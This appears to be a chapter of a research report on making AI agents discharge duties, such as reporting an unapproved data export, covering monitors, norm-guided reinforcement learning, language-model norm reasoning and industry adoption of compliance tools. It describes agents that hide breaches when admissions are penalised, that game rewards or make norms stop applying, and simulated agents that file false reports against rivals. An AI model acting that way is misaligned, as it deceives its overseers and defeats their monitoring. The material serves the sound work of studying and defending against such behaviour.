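AgenticRei guarantees that a duty is issued whatever the agent does next, because its ObligationManager registers the duty before the agent sees the result of its call. Discharging (fulfilling) the duty is up to the agent, and AgenticRei checks whether it has done so through deadlines and later audits. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can bypass the policy engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip the check. In these terms, AgenticRei enforces its verdicts, but discharge of the duties that come with them is voluntary.

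Even when somebody else carries out the duty, it isn't obvious when it counts as done. In 2012 a student asked on a mailing list for XACML users how enforcement points handle obligations. One reply in the thread, *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, pointed out that a duty to send an email could mean that the email is in a queue, that it has gone out, or that the recipient has returned a signed acknowledgement. Another reply noted that the decision point has no way to detect whether the enforcement point failed to comply. The choice of definition matters for OpenAI's email to the Medicare tip-off inbox, which would have met the second definition long before the third.

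Joshi and colleagues are still building a way to require evidence from the recipient. The security officer's system would issue a signed credential confirming that the notice had arrived, and the credential would go into the same database as the duty. One query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and proof of discharge.

*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a record of a duty should contain: who is responsible, who may discharge it, when it starts, when it is due, and which kinds of act count. To discharge a duty, an authorised party must act after it starts and before the deadline. If a later event undoes the effect of that act, the duty reopens. In trace B, a notice at 10:40 would not count if the agent deleted it from the queue at 10:45. The policy may also let a responsible party postpone a duty, but only by naming an owner, a condition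 and a later deadline.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that prompts the agent as soon as an event triggers a duty. If the contract requires the response to be the agent's next action, ContrAgent rejects any other action. It keeps a looser duty, such as confirming every refund, open until the agent fulfils it. When the session closes, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every open duty. The agent can still do nothing, but ContrAgent then marks the run as failed, even if the duty had no deadline.

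*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine that checks an in-car assistant's proposed actions for unmet obligations before they run. The engine starts from the assistant's latest observation, applies the actions taken since and those now proposed, and checks whether the result would break a rule, for example by leaving a window open. It then lists the missing actions. This suits duties about conditions a program can observe, such as whether a window is closed. A duty to give notice of a breach is harder to handle, because the agent may not know that it has caused one.

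The most reliable option is to take the duty away from the agent. Lee and Lee did this for duties about content, such as removing protected fields before release. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when they stated the duty in the prompt, but never when they compiled it into a constraint on the tool call. However, the constraint covers only the fields it names, and sensitive values elsewhere in the data got through in all seven cases they tested.

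Likewise, the software that detects an unapproved export can also send a fixed notice, so that rule 3 no longer depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent is still the best source for some of the content, such as why it exported the records and where else it sent them. The company could therefore split rule 3 into an automatic alert when the monitor finds the export and a separate duty for the agent to explain it within 60 minutes.

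## Training agents to follow norms and testing whether they do

Whether an agent explains its own export within 60 minutes depends largely on its training. Some researchers train small agents with rewards and penalties computed from formal norms. Others test how language models interpret norms and behave under them. The small agents only play simple games, but their results clearly show why it is hard to train agents to fulfil duties that follow a violation.

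### A theorem prover inside the training loop

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, which specifies an action for each situation. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) attached a normative supervisor to such an agent. Before each move, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, runs a theorem prover and removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options. If every action breaks some norm, it recommends the actions that break the fewest.

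Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same prover as a referee during training. An action that the prover shows to be forbidden costs the agent a fixed penalty, and other actions cost nothing. The test was a tiny version of Pac-Man with one ghost, on a grid of five squares by three. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under the counts-as rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

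| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Penalties in training and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the score, because the agent had never learned to play within the norms. Neufeld compares this to driving up to a private road, finding that entry is forbidden, and having to turn back. With penalties alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Combining the filter with penalties worked best. The agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when Pac-Man ran into it just as he ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible. When Neufeld added a strong permission to eat the blue ghost, the agents trained with penalties went back to eating 0.851 ghosts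 per game.

### Why one penalty cannot separate trace B from trace C

Neufeld also describes a case that this method gets wrong. An agent can choose action a, b or c. It ought to do a, and if it doesn't, it ought to do b. The supervisor adds a strict rule that the agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to do a forbids both b and c. Because strict rules defeat defeasible ones, the duty to do b as second best disappears, and the agent gets the same penalty for b as for c.

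For our agent, the three actions could be refusing a request for the customer table, exporting it with a notice, and exporting it silently. Suppose the agent gains 8 points for the export, loses 5 for a violation, and loses 1 for the effort of sending the notice. Exporting with a notice, as in trace B, then earns 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 points, while exporting silently, as in trace C, earns 8 − 5 = 3. An agent that exports at all will therefore learn not to report the export.

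Adding a second penalty for the missed notice makes reporting the better choice. If that penalty is 4 points, silence leaves the agent with 8 − 5 − 4 = −1, which is 3 points less than it gets by reporting. Raising the original 5-point penalty doesn't help, because it lowers both totals by the same amount. Neufeld proves a related result, that changing the size of the penalty never changes which policies count as most compliant.

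Applying the second penalty also requires memory, because the current situation doesn't show a missed notice unless it includes a record of the export.

### Restraining bolts

One way to add memory is to compute the reward from a temporal formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. An authority writes rules in temporal logic on finite traces. The rules refer to the authority's own observations of the world, which may differ from the agent's. The agent keeps its ordinary reward and receives an extra one whenever its trace so far satisfies a rule. A finite automaton for each rule tracks the relevant history.

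Rewarding compliance goes wrong for conditional norms, which are satisfied whenever their condition is false. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that their agents got stuck in cycles because every extra step without a violation earned another reward. In their worked example, a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market, and a norm forbids taking wood from trees. No compliance reward works, because it has to be above 103.1 points for the merchant to leave the trees alone but below 60.0 for him to finish the journey. Otherwise, he does better by staying in a bandit area and making hopeless attempts to escape.

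Our reporting rule has the same weakness. The formula G(e → F≤60 n) is true at every moment before the first export, so an agent rewarded each minute for satisfying it would have a reason to keep its session open and do nothing.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore write formulas for violations and attach a penalty to each one, so that an agent earns nothing for a norm that isn't in force. They took the idea from Anderson's flag for violation, but gave every norm its own number. For the export rules, the violation formulas are:

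- Ban: F e
- Reporting rule: F(e ∧ (¬n U t)), where t is the timer event 60 minutes after the export

An automaton that has detected a violation normally stays in its final state, so it can't detect a second one. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes resetting it after each violation. With resets, the agent gets one penalty on trace B for breaking the ban, and on trace C it gets the same penalty plus one for the missed notice. On trace E it gets two penalties for breaking the ban and none for reporting, since one notice satisfies the formula for both exports. If it sent no notice on trace E, it would be penalized for only one missed notice, as it was with sanction s3, because the reset at 11:00 erases the record of the 10:30 export.

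The designer still has to choose the penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan acknowledge in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that their earlier method depended on trial and error and needed retraining whenever a norm changed. Their new method treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks the objectives strictly. The 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning gives a reason to avoid strict rankings. If every useful action carries a small risk of breaking the top norm, the agent ignores everything else, including its task. An agent that works with customer records always has some chance of exporting one by mistake, so under a strict ranking it might refuse to open the database.

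The 2026 paper instead lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one, and searches for suitable penalties by training many agents. It uses neural networks, which can handle a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 55 pellets. Like the earlier work, it assumes that a separate program correctly labels each situation. For the export policy, the counts-as rules do this labeling.

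Someone also has to choose numbers when an agent plans without learning. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), these numbers are weights on violations, and an agent picks the decision that minimizes weighted violations in the worst case consistent with its information. The weights allow the logic to represent contrary-to-duty obligations.

Penalties can also stop an agent from doing its job. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can work out an unstated norm from the sanctions they observe. Its learning agents earned 10 points for each step towards the goal, and lost 20 for a norm violation and 5 for a collision. The table gives the results for two kinds of neural network on layouts that they had seen in training:

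| | Task done | Task done without breaking the norm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100.0% and 98.3% | 6.7% and 8.7% |
| Penalties | 10.7% and 16.0% | 8.0% and 12.7% |

The penalties eliminated most of the task success and added very little compliant success. The agents seem to have learned to wait because waiting avoids penalties for violations. The experiment removed the collision and norm penalties together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the drop in task success.

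### Constraints and norm avoidance

Instead of adding penalties, a designer can restrict the agent to policies that satisfy the norm. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express a norm as a probability requirement, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard". Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm, then goes through the situations one by one, looking for an action that has a higher reward and keeps the probability high enough.

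They prove that without random exploration the algorithm ends at a policy that no single change can improve, which may not be the best one overall. They tested it on two models with four and six states, and it found the best policy on the smaller one. On the larger one it got stuck, and even with exploration it found the best policy for the hazard rule in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The algorithm has no contrary-to-duty rule, so it allows every action once the agent can no longer satisfy the norm. If the norm is "finish the task without an unapproved export", an agent that has already exported records is free to do whatever earns the most reward, which would usually not include reporting the export. The designer would have to add the reporting duty as a separate constraint.

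*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a learning agent with a set of advisors that play the part of Jiminy Cricket. The advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer or the police. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, including exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, and the agent learns from their judgement. Writing these arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

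The thesis is mainly about when a norm applies, so it is more relevant to rule 4 than to rule 3. But it also studies what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, a problem that affects every method in this section. An agent that learns from penalties may find a way to make the norm stop applying. In one kind of test scenario, the agent can reach a state that defeats the norm blocking its way to the goal. Our agent could do the same if it were able to start a nightly backup and thereby trigger the backup exception. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. As with the agent that could close its own account, the safest defence is to keep such conditions out of the agent's control.

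Applied to the export rules, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | After an unapproved export | Does trace B score better than trace C? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed penalty from the prover | Reporting and silence cost the same | No |
| Reward for satisfying each formula | The agent keeps earning if it reports in time | Yes, but idle agents also earn |
| Separate penalty for each violation | Silence costs extra | Yes |
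| One constraint against exporting | Every action is allowed | No |

### Language models that read norms

A language model can discuss a norm without anyone first translating it into a reward, so the first question is whether it recognises norms. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models sentences describing real duties or everyday situations and asked whether each was deontic, meaning that it expresses an obligation. They then added words such as "must" or "ought to".

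When the everyday sentences lacked words such as "must" and "have to", models almost never identified an obligation (0% to 4% of cases). Adding these words raised the share to between 54% and 98%, depending on the model. "Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest. The words influenced people less, raising their ratings of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o.

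The question may have exaggerated the effect, because someone could reasonably call "you must bring an umbrella" deontic based on its grammar. But the effect persisted when the researchers asked directly whether the sentence was an obligation. Adding examples with worked reasoning to the prompt reduced the effect.

For policy writers, the opposite error, missing a real duty, is probably more important. GPT-4o recognised 99% of the sentences about real duties that contained an obligation word, but only 6% of those that didn't. A model might therefore not recognise "breaches go to the security officer within the hour" as a duty. It is safer to write "the agent must send a notice".

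*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models that accept both text and images. It used 30 short stories about five norms, such as not littering and keeping one's place in a queue, each also presented as a comic strip. Models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether anyone punished the offender. The models did better on text than on images, and the best two, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96% of the text questions correctly.

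All five models had trouble with more complex norms. The most complex stories were about metanorms, in which a bystander punishes other bystanders for letting a violation pass. These stories are the closest the study comes to rule 3, because the bystanders' duty arises only when somebody breaks the first norm. The scores may be somewhat too high, since GPT-4o also wrote the stories.

Other researchers let a prover check the model's reasoning. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. The procedure has four steps:

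1. The model translates the case into a chosen logic.
2. Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that the formulas are well formed and don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees where it failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The researchers compared ordinary first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. SDL did best, and with it GPT-4o reached a valid proof in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic produced fewer formatting errors and did best on everyday reasoning, but it validated fewer explanations overall.

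This doesn't show that SDL is the right logic for the export rules. The cases covered classical logic, everyday reasoning, default reasoning, permissions and duties, and bioethics, but had no separate group for duties after a violation. If a model translated our rules directly into SDL and added the fact of an export, Isabelle would find the contradiction and reject them. The model could pass this check by writing the false-alarm rule as ¬e → O¬n, which removes the contradiction but produces the pragmatic oddity. Isabelle would accept these formulas without checking whether they match the policy.

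The revisions have a similar weakness. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the model has to show that the doctor ought to give it. GPT-4o's revision for SDL added that the doctor ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. This completes the proof, but it almost assumes the conclusion. If a model translates a company's policy in this way, someone needs to read every sentence it adds.

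Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in October 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes when answering questions about texts. But an agent that reports its own export may lose access it needs for its task, while a model that correctly answers "yes, the agent should have reported this" loses nothing.

### Language models that report others and themselves

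*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* puts agents in situations where following a norm means giving something up. Each group of agents competed in one of three simulations: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, or fishing in a shared lake. Each agent's prompt contained its norms. Agents could report one another, and an agent that was removed earned nothing from then on. Half the agents were "bad". Some were told to win at all costs, and others had been fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code.

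The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good ones, although both had been given the same instructions to follow them. In the first version, any report removed its target. The bad agents in the marketing and chatbot simulations filed many false reports against rivals, so good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. They had not been trained to do this. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

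The researchers then tried several ways of checking reports. Having a small language model verify each report improved the results in all 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing any agent whose report turned out to be false worked very well in some combinations, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents also make mistakes.

The most consistent method gives every reporter a reputation that starts at 2/3. The small model checks an accusation only when the reputations of the accusers add up to at least 2/3, so one new reporter is enough to start a check. Each false report also costs more than the last. Suppose an agent has made one true report and two false ones, and the first false report counts three times as much as a true one. With α = 2 and β = 1 as starting values, its reputation is:

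(2 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 3/13, or about 0.23

Three such agents would have to accuse the same target before the small model checked the claim. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The lesson for a company with several agents on the same database is that a duty to report others needs its own protection against abuse. A false accusation from a rival agent breaches rule 2 and can do more harm than an agent's false alarm about itself. The simulations are simpler than real deployments, and every agent in them is either good or bad.

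Self-reporting has a different problem, because the agent's notice may be the only evidence of the breach. Suppose an export and a missed notice each carry a penalty of 10, and the company detects 30% of unreported exports. An agent that reports an export is always penalised 10, while one that stays silent is penalised 20 in 30% of cases, or 6 on average. With these penalties, reporting is better for the agent only if the company detects more than half of unreported exports, even if sending the notice itself carries no penalty. Penalising breaches that agents admit can therefore train them to hide breaches.

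OpenAI researchers described a way around this in December 2025. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, reporting where it had and hadn't followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. The confessions often included faults that the answers had concealed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

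We can read this as training for something like rule 3, but the duty is easier in two ways. First, the model writes a confession whenever asked, whether or not it has broken an instruction, so the duty is unconditional and a report of "no violations" is never a false alarm. Second, the request tells the model when to report, whereas our agent has to recognize on its own that it has made an unapproved export and then interrupt its task to send a notice.

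### Starting the test after the breach

Most tests check for violations and stop when they find one, but testing whether an agent fulfils rule 3 requires continuing past the violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does this in a small model by forcing the agent to make the move that violates its first duty, then checking whether the contrary-to-duty obligation is true in the state the agent reaches. The paper's logic defines a duty as whatever follows from acting optimally for the agent's rewards, so this check establishes what the agent ought to do next, but not whether a trained agent would do it. The same design can test that too.

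Waiting for violations to happen naturally is expensive. If an agent makes an unapproved export in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 50,000 runs to observe 50 of them. It is much cheaper to start the agent from a session whose log already contains the export:

| Log at the start of the run | What the agent should do | What the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One unapproved export | Send a notice within 60 minutes | Silence, or a late notice |
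| No export | Send no notice | False alarms, which may increase if training punishes silence |
| One approved export | Send no notice | An agent that reports every export |
| Two unapproved exports | Report both | An agent that reports only the first |
| One unapproved export and a missed deadline | Suspend its access, and still send the notice if the company wants late ones | An agent that stops at the first missed duty |

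The second and third rows matter as much as the first, because an agent that always sends a notice would pass the first row without having learned the rule.

A planted log entry is still easier to report than a real breach, because an agent that exported records to finish its task on time may have the same reason to hide the export. An agent that only finds an export in its log has no such reason. Testers should therefore also set up tasks that tempt the agent to export records, for example by giving it an urgent deadline and an approver who doesn't answer. They can then count how many of the runs in which it exports records end with a notice.

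## Deciding whether to adopt these formalisms: the record in industry

A company that follows the advice so far has to build and maintain a rule base, monitors, a gate and a set of tests. Judging by the available surveys, few companies have done even part of this. Logan's *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, a 2016 review, collects several studies of how widely industry used agent technology, the field in which normative multi-agent systems developed.

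### Agent platforms in industry

Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum ran an online survey of agent projects in 2008 and received 25 responses, two of them from industry. Of the projects, 8% had led to a large-scale deployment and 56% had produced a prototype or a laboratory demonstration. The Dignums advertised the survey on an academic mailing list, so it may have missed industrial projects. As a check, they read 29 papers from the industrial track of the field's main conference and found that 24% described real applications that went beyond a prototype.

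In 2014 Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer surveyed 152 applications and classed 46 as mature. Only 10% of the mature ones clearly ran on a belief-desire-intention platform, compared with 16% of all the applications, and those mature ones all used JACK. Müller and Fischer didn't know the platform for some applications, so the true share may be higher. They also warn that their call for participation stressed multi-agent topics, which may partly explain why 82% of the applications were about coordinating many agents and only 9% were about intelligent agents.

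*Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications* (2024) found that acceptance of agent systems in industry had hardly grown since 2005, when a roadmap from AgentLink, an EU-funded project, estimated that they would need at least 20 years to reach industrial maturity. It mentions some commercial successes, such as a control system that the company Actoron delivered for a German waste incineration plant in 2017. But it also notes that only 89 of the 152 surveyed applications had been confirmed as active, and that academics had started 61% of them.

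People who work on agents are more optimistic. In *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, Leitão and Karnouskos analysed 118 answers from 2015. Half the respondents came from universities, and more than 80% had at least four years of experience with agents. Even in this group, only 55% of engineers and developers thought the technology was mature enough for production, compared with 72% of managers.

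These studies count agent platforms, so they don't measure the use of deontic logic. A company can run a Jadex agent that has no norms, or check its procedures against formal obligations without using agents. But tools like JaCaMo need an agent platform to run on, so the surveys do give an upper limit on how far that branch of the field has spread. The researchers also gave norms little attention. Leitão and Karnouskos grouped the possible obstacles to adoption under eight headings, including cost, hardware and standards, and none of the eight is about norms. Logan's review lists reasoning about norms among topics for the longer term.

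### Checking business processes against regulations

Deontic logic came closest to use in ordinary companies through software that checks business processes, such as the ordered steps for handling a complaint, against regulations. Hashmi (2015), in *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks*, links the demand for such software to the laws that followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. Of the seven frameworks he compares, COMPAS and BPMN-Q express rules in temporal logic, and PENELOPE derives obligations and permissions with a logic of events. Process Compliance Logic (PCL), from Governatori's group, combines defeasible rules with the repair operator ⊗.

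The group's checker, Regorous, applies PCL to a process before the company puts it into operation. Governatori, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, and the group's other papers describe the procedure:

1. Somebody annotates each task in the process model with its effects, such as "records the cause of the complaint".
2. Regorous generates every path through the model, going round each loop once.
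3. Along each path, it adds up the effects and replaces earlier facts that conflict with later ones.
4. At each task, a reasoner works out which obligations begin, and Regorous carries over those still open from earlier tasks.
5. Regorous marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the process has compensated for any violation.

A process is fully compliant if every path complies, and partially compliant if at least one does. A path with a violation still complies if the process compensates for it. Suppose the company modelled our agent's work as a process with traces A to D as its possible paths, and joined the ban and the reporting rule with ⊗. Regorous would accept A, B and D, reject C and classify the process as partially compliant. The designer would learn before deployment that the agent can export records without reporting it. However, Regorous goes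 through each loop only once, so it could miss a fault that requires a repeated export, as on trace E.

Governatori points out that the method needs only a sequence of annotated events, so it can also check a process while it runs or replay a log afterwards. The log is the more realistic input for a language-model agent, which has no diagram of its possible paths.

PCL distinguishes more kinds of obligation than the export rules have needed so far. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, illustrates them with clauses from Australian regulations:

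| Kind of obligation | Clause | Similar rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: due at one moment | A telecoms company must acknowledge a complaint made in person or by phone immediately | Log an export in the same step |
| Achievement, and early action doesn't count | It must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days | Send a notice within 60 minutes of an export |
| Achievement, and early action counts | Some people moving cash across the border must report it at any time before the movement | Warn the security officer before an export |
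| Maintenance: must hold throughout | The company must not pursue a disputed debt while it is investigating the complaint | Do not export records without approval |

An obligation that remains in force after it is violated is called perdurant. If the company still wants late notices, the duty to report an export is perdurant, and missing the deadline is a violation that a late notice doesn't undo. PCL has separate symbols for perdurant and non-perdurant obligations, so whoever encodes the rule has to choose between them.

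### What a trial with a real regulation cost

*Semantic Business Process Regulatory Compliance Checking Using LegalRuleML* (Governatori, Hashmi and colleagues, 2016) reports a six-week pilot with an Australian telecoms company with about 70,000 customers, and with the company's regulator. The pilot covered the complaint-handling chapter of the industry's consumer code, which has about 100 paragraphs and relies on about 120 terms defined elsewhere in the code.

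One specialist from the group encoded the chapter by hand in about two weeks, producing 176 formal statements that the regulator considered a suitable interpretation. Of these, 33 only define terms, as the counts-as rules do for our agent. Such definitions can be intricate. For example, a first call to report a fault is not necessarily a complaint, but it becomes one if the customer says so, and a company that is unsure must ask.

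Only seven further statements rank one rule above another. Either the rules in this code seldom conflict, or the encoding includes most exceptions in the rules' conditions. This suggests that theoretical work overemphasizes conflicts, though one chapter of one code is a small sample.

The company had no formal models of its processes. Its staff knew the code but had never used process-modelling software, so two one-day workshops were spent teaching them to use it and drawing the models. On the morning of a third day they learned to annotate tasks, and they finished the annotations that afternoon. Regorous then found breaches of the new code. The company already knew about some of them, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine.

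Computing time was not a problem in the pilot. The largest model, with 41 tasks and roughly 24,000 states, took about 40 seconds on a laptop, even though deciding whether a process is partially compliant is NP-complete in general and deciding full compliance is coNP-complete.

The pilot is clearly limited as evidence, partly because the people who built Regorous also ran the trial and wrote the report. They write that the close analysis the method requires revealed some of the breaches, which would be hard to detect by hand. But they didn't measure how many a lawyer would have found in six weeks without software, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing the process models.

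Every result also depends on the annotations. If nobody records that a task involves a complaint, the duties about complaints never take effect and the process passes. Regorous therefore requires the user to justify each rule that the process never triggers. A monitor for our agent could have the same requirement. If the reporting rule hasn't applied once in a year, somebody should check whether the agent has behaved well or the detector has stopped recognising exports.

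Governatori describes successful pilots in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building. They show that a small team can encode a real regulation and use the encoding to find actual breaches, but not that any of the companies kept using the software after the researchers left.

### Machine-readable law and data sharing

For the telecoms code, Governatori and colleagues wrote the rules in LegalRuleML, a format for legal norms that was about to enter public review as a standard in 2016. A LegalRuleML document has three parts: metadata about the legal sources, the formal statements, and contexts that link each statement to the clause it came from.

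The links are most useful when the law changes. The telecoms code has a 2012 and a 2016 version. Section 8.2.1 is the same in both, so both versions link to one formal rule. Section 8.4.1 changed, so each version links to its own rule. A program can then judge a complaint by the version in force at the time, without a second copy of every unchanged rule. An export policy needs the same kind of history, as in the earlier example of a permission added on Tuesday for an export made on Monday.

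LegalRuleML doesn't specify how a program should reason with the rules. In the pilot, the document was automatically translated into PCL, but another tool could translate it into a different logic. The company's experts found the format hard to understand. Governatori and colleagues concluded that people are much better at using such documents than creating them, and that extracting rules from legal text is the "showstopper".

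The DAPRECO knowledge base, a larger effort of the same kind, encodes the GDPR. It shows that logicians can formalise a major law, but not that companies will run their operations on the result.

Production use has gone further in data sharing, through agreements written in ODRL. But the widely used implementation carries out no duties, even though the standard has included them for years.

### Why companies used so little of this

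Logan thinks agent programming languages failed because they offered developers too little. Their common features let an agent choose among prewritten plans and try another plan when one fails. A programmer can get the same behaviour with slightly more code in an ordinary language, without learning a new style of programming. Agent languages gave little help with the hard parts, such as deciding which goals to adopt or how to keep two plans from interfering. Coordination methods like auctions offered clearer advantages, sometimes with mathematical guarantees, and programmers could write those in any language. In a few areas, such as military simulation, the benefits of agent languages did outweigh their drawbacks.

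The same reasoning applies to our export policy. In a few lines of code, a programmer can write "when an unapproved export appears in the log, start a 60-minute timer, and if no notice arrives, suspend the agent's access". This implements a contrary-to-duty obligation followed by a second one, without deontic logic. Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise, because the program never derives one duty from another. A company with five rules therefore gains little from a logic that solves the paradox. Such a logic becomes useful when there are too many rules for one person to foresee how they interact.

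Logan rejects three other explanations. One is that new programming methods take a long time to spread, as object-oriented programming took nearly twenty years. He replies that programmers adopted object-oriented programming because of new kinds of application, such as graphical interfaces, but that developers were already building the equivalent applications for agents, such as autonomous vehicles, without agent languages. The 2024 comparison supports him, since eight more years made little difference.

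He also doubts that poor tools were the main cause. Early C++ had worse development tools than C, and programmers switched anyway because it made certain applications easier to write. Leitão and Karnouskos's respondents put more weight on tools, and 90% of those with over ten years of experience thought that modern development environments would lead to wider use. The 2024 comparison adds that research software usually stops at an early stage of readiness, and that without industrial users there is then no reason to improve it. For compliance checking, the pilot suggests that tools were a secondary obstacle. Regorous was fast enough and the staff learned in a day how to annotate tasks, but they struggled with LegalRuleML and needed a better interface.

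The last explanation Logan rejects is that the applications are in interaction between agents. Michael Winikoff had therefore advised researchers to work on interaction and stop designing languages for single agents. Logan answers that the applications may be there only because support for single intelligent agents is so weak, in which case the advice would be self-fulfilling. Winikoff also pointed to a lack of ways to assure that a multi-agent system behaves correctly, which Logan accepts as a valid concern but leaves out of his analysis. This concern matters more for norms, because a formal rule that a monitor can check is one means of assurance.

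Several further explanations are specific to deontic logic.

**The owner can block the agent.** A company that owns both the database and the agent can block the export, so it has less need for a theory of violations. No survey tested this explanation, but it fits the settings where these ideas were tried. In those settings, the rule-maker doesn't control the party that the rule binds. A telecoms regulator can't stop a company's staff from mishandling a complaint, and a firm that has given data to a partner can't control what the partner does with it. The explanation covers bans better than duties to act, because blocking an agent can't make it send a required notice.

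**Allow/deny engines met the need that companies paid for.** XACML had obligations by 2012, but the newer language Cedar omits them. Cedar's designers could have followed XACML's example, so the omission is fairly good evidence that customers could manage without obligations. The designers may also have left them out to keep policies easy to analyse.

**Few agents could break a rule except through a bug.** Winikoff found that most systems in the industrial tracks of 2010 and 2012 didn't need goal-based agents. When a program that follows a fixed script breaks a rule, the remedy is to fix the program. This was probably a major reason for low adoption, but it no longer holds. OpenAI's agent wasn't following a script when it got into the Medicare portal. If a lack of autonomous agents was the main obstacle, demand for norms with consequences should now rise. So far the evidence for that is mostly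 research prototypes like AgenticRei.

**Writing the rules takes legal and logical skill.** The pilot directly supports this explanation, even though its researchers had every reason to present their method well. Two weeks is a modest amount of time to encode one chapter, but it is harder to find someone who can read a consumer code as a lawyer would and also knows the difference between a perdurant and a non-perdurant obligation. Language models could reduce the work, but given the experiments with Isabelle, it would be unwise to do without that skilled reader.

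**Temporal logic already had mature verification software.** Hashmi's comparison shows that it was common, and in a talk on compliance tools, Governatori gave a second reason for its popularity, its surface similarity to deontic notions. As we saw, temporal formulas also handle most of the export rules, so the choice was often reasonable. These reasons explain only why companies that wanted a formal method chose temporal logic, and most companies didn't use any formal method.

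**Logicians don't agree on which deontic logic to use.** This probably deterred few companies directly, because those in the pilots never had to choose one and ODRL came into use before its formal meaning was settled. The disagreement could matter more when an outside body has to accept the result. Hashmi warns that a framework with a weak model of norms may be unsuitable for certifying compliance.

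### What adoption costs and when it pays

The telecoms pilot is the best guide to the cost, although a chapter of law and an agent's policy need different kinds of work:

| Work | Telecoms pilot | Export policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | About two weeks for one specialist | Short, apart from the decisions about late notices, repeated exports and delegation |
| Have somebody with authority check them | The regulator | The legal department and the security officer |
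| Describe what the system does | Two workshop days to draw the processes | Counts-as rules for every tool and route out of the database |
| Label tasks or events | One day, including training | A program that labels log entries, and tests for it |
| Run the checks | Up to 40 seconds for each process | Milliseconds for each tool call |
| Connect the data sources | Not reported | Database, network, approval and incident logs |
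| Keep the rules up to date | Not reported | Review whenever a tool, rule or exception changes |

For the agent, the largest costs are likely to be in the rows the pilot doesn't report. *A Mashup based Framework for Business Process Compliance Checking* notes that compliance systems have to combine data from many sources, and that approaches relying on a single event log need that log to be very complete. Our monitor also needs a very complete log, because if one approval is missing from it, trace D looks like trace C. Maintenance is also a long-term cost. In Leitão and Karnouskos's survey, 89% of managers said that maintenance and support costs affect whether industry accepts agents, and none disagreed.

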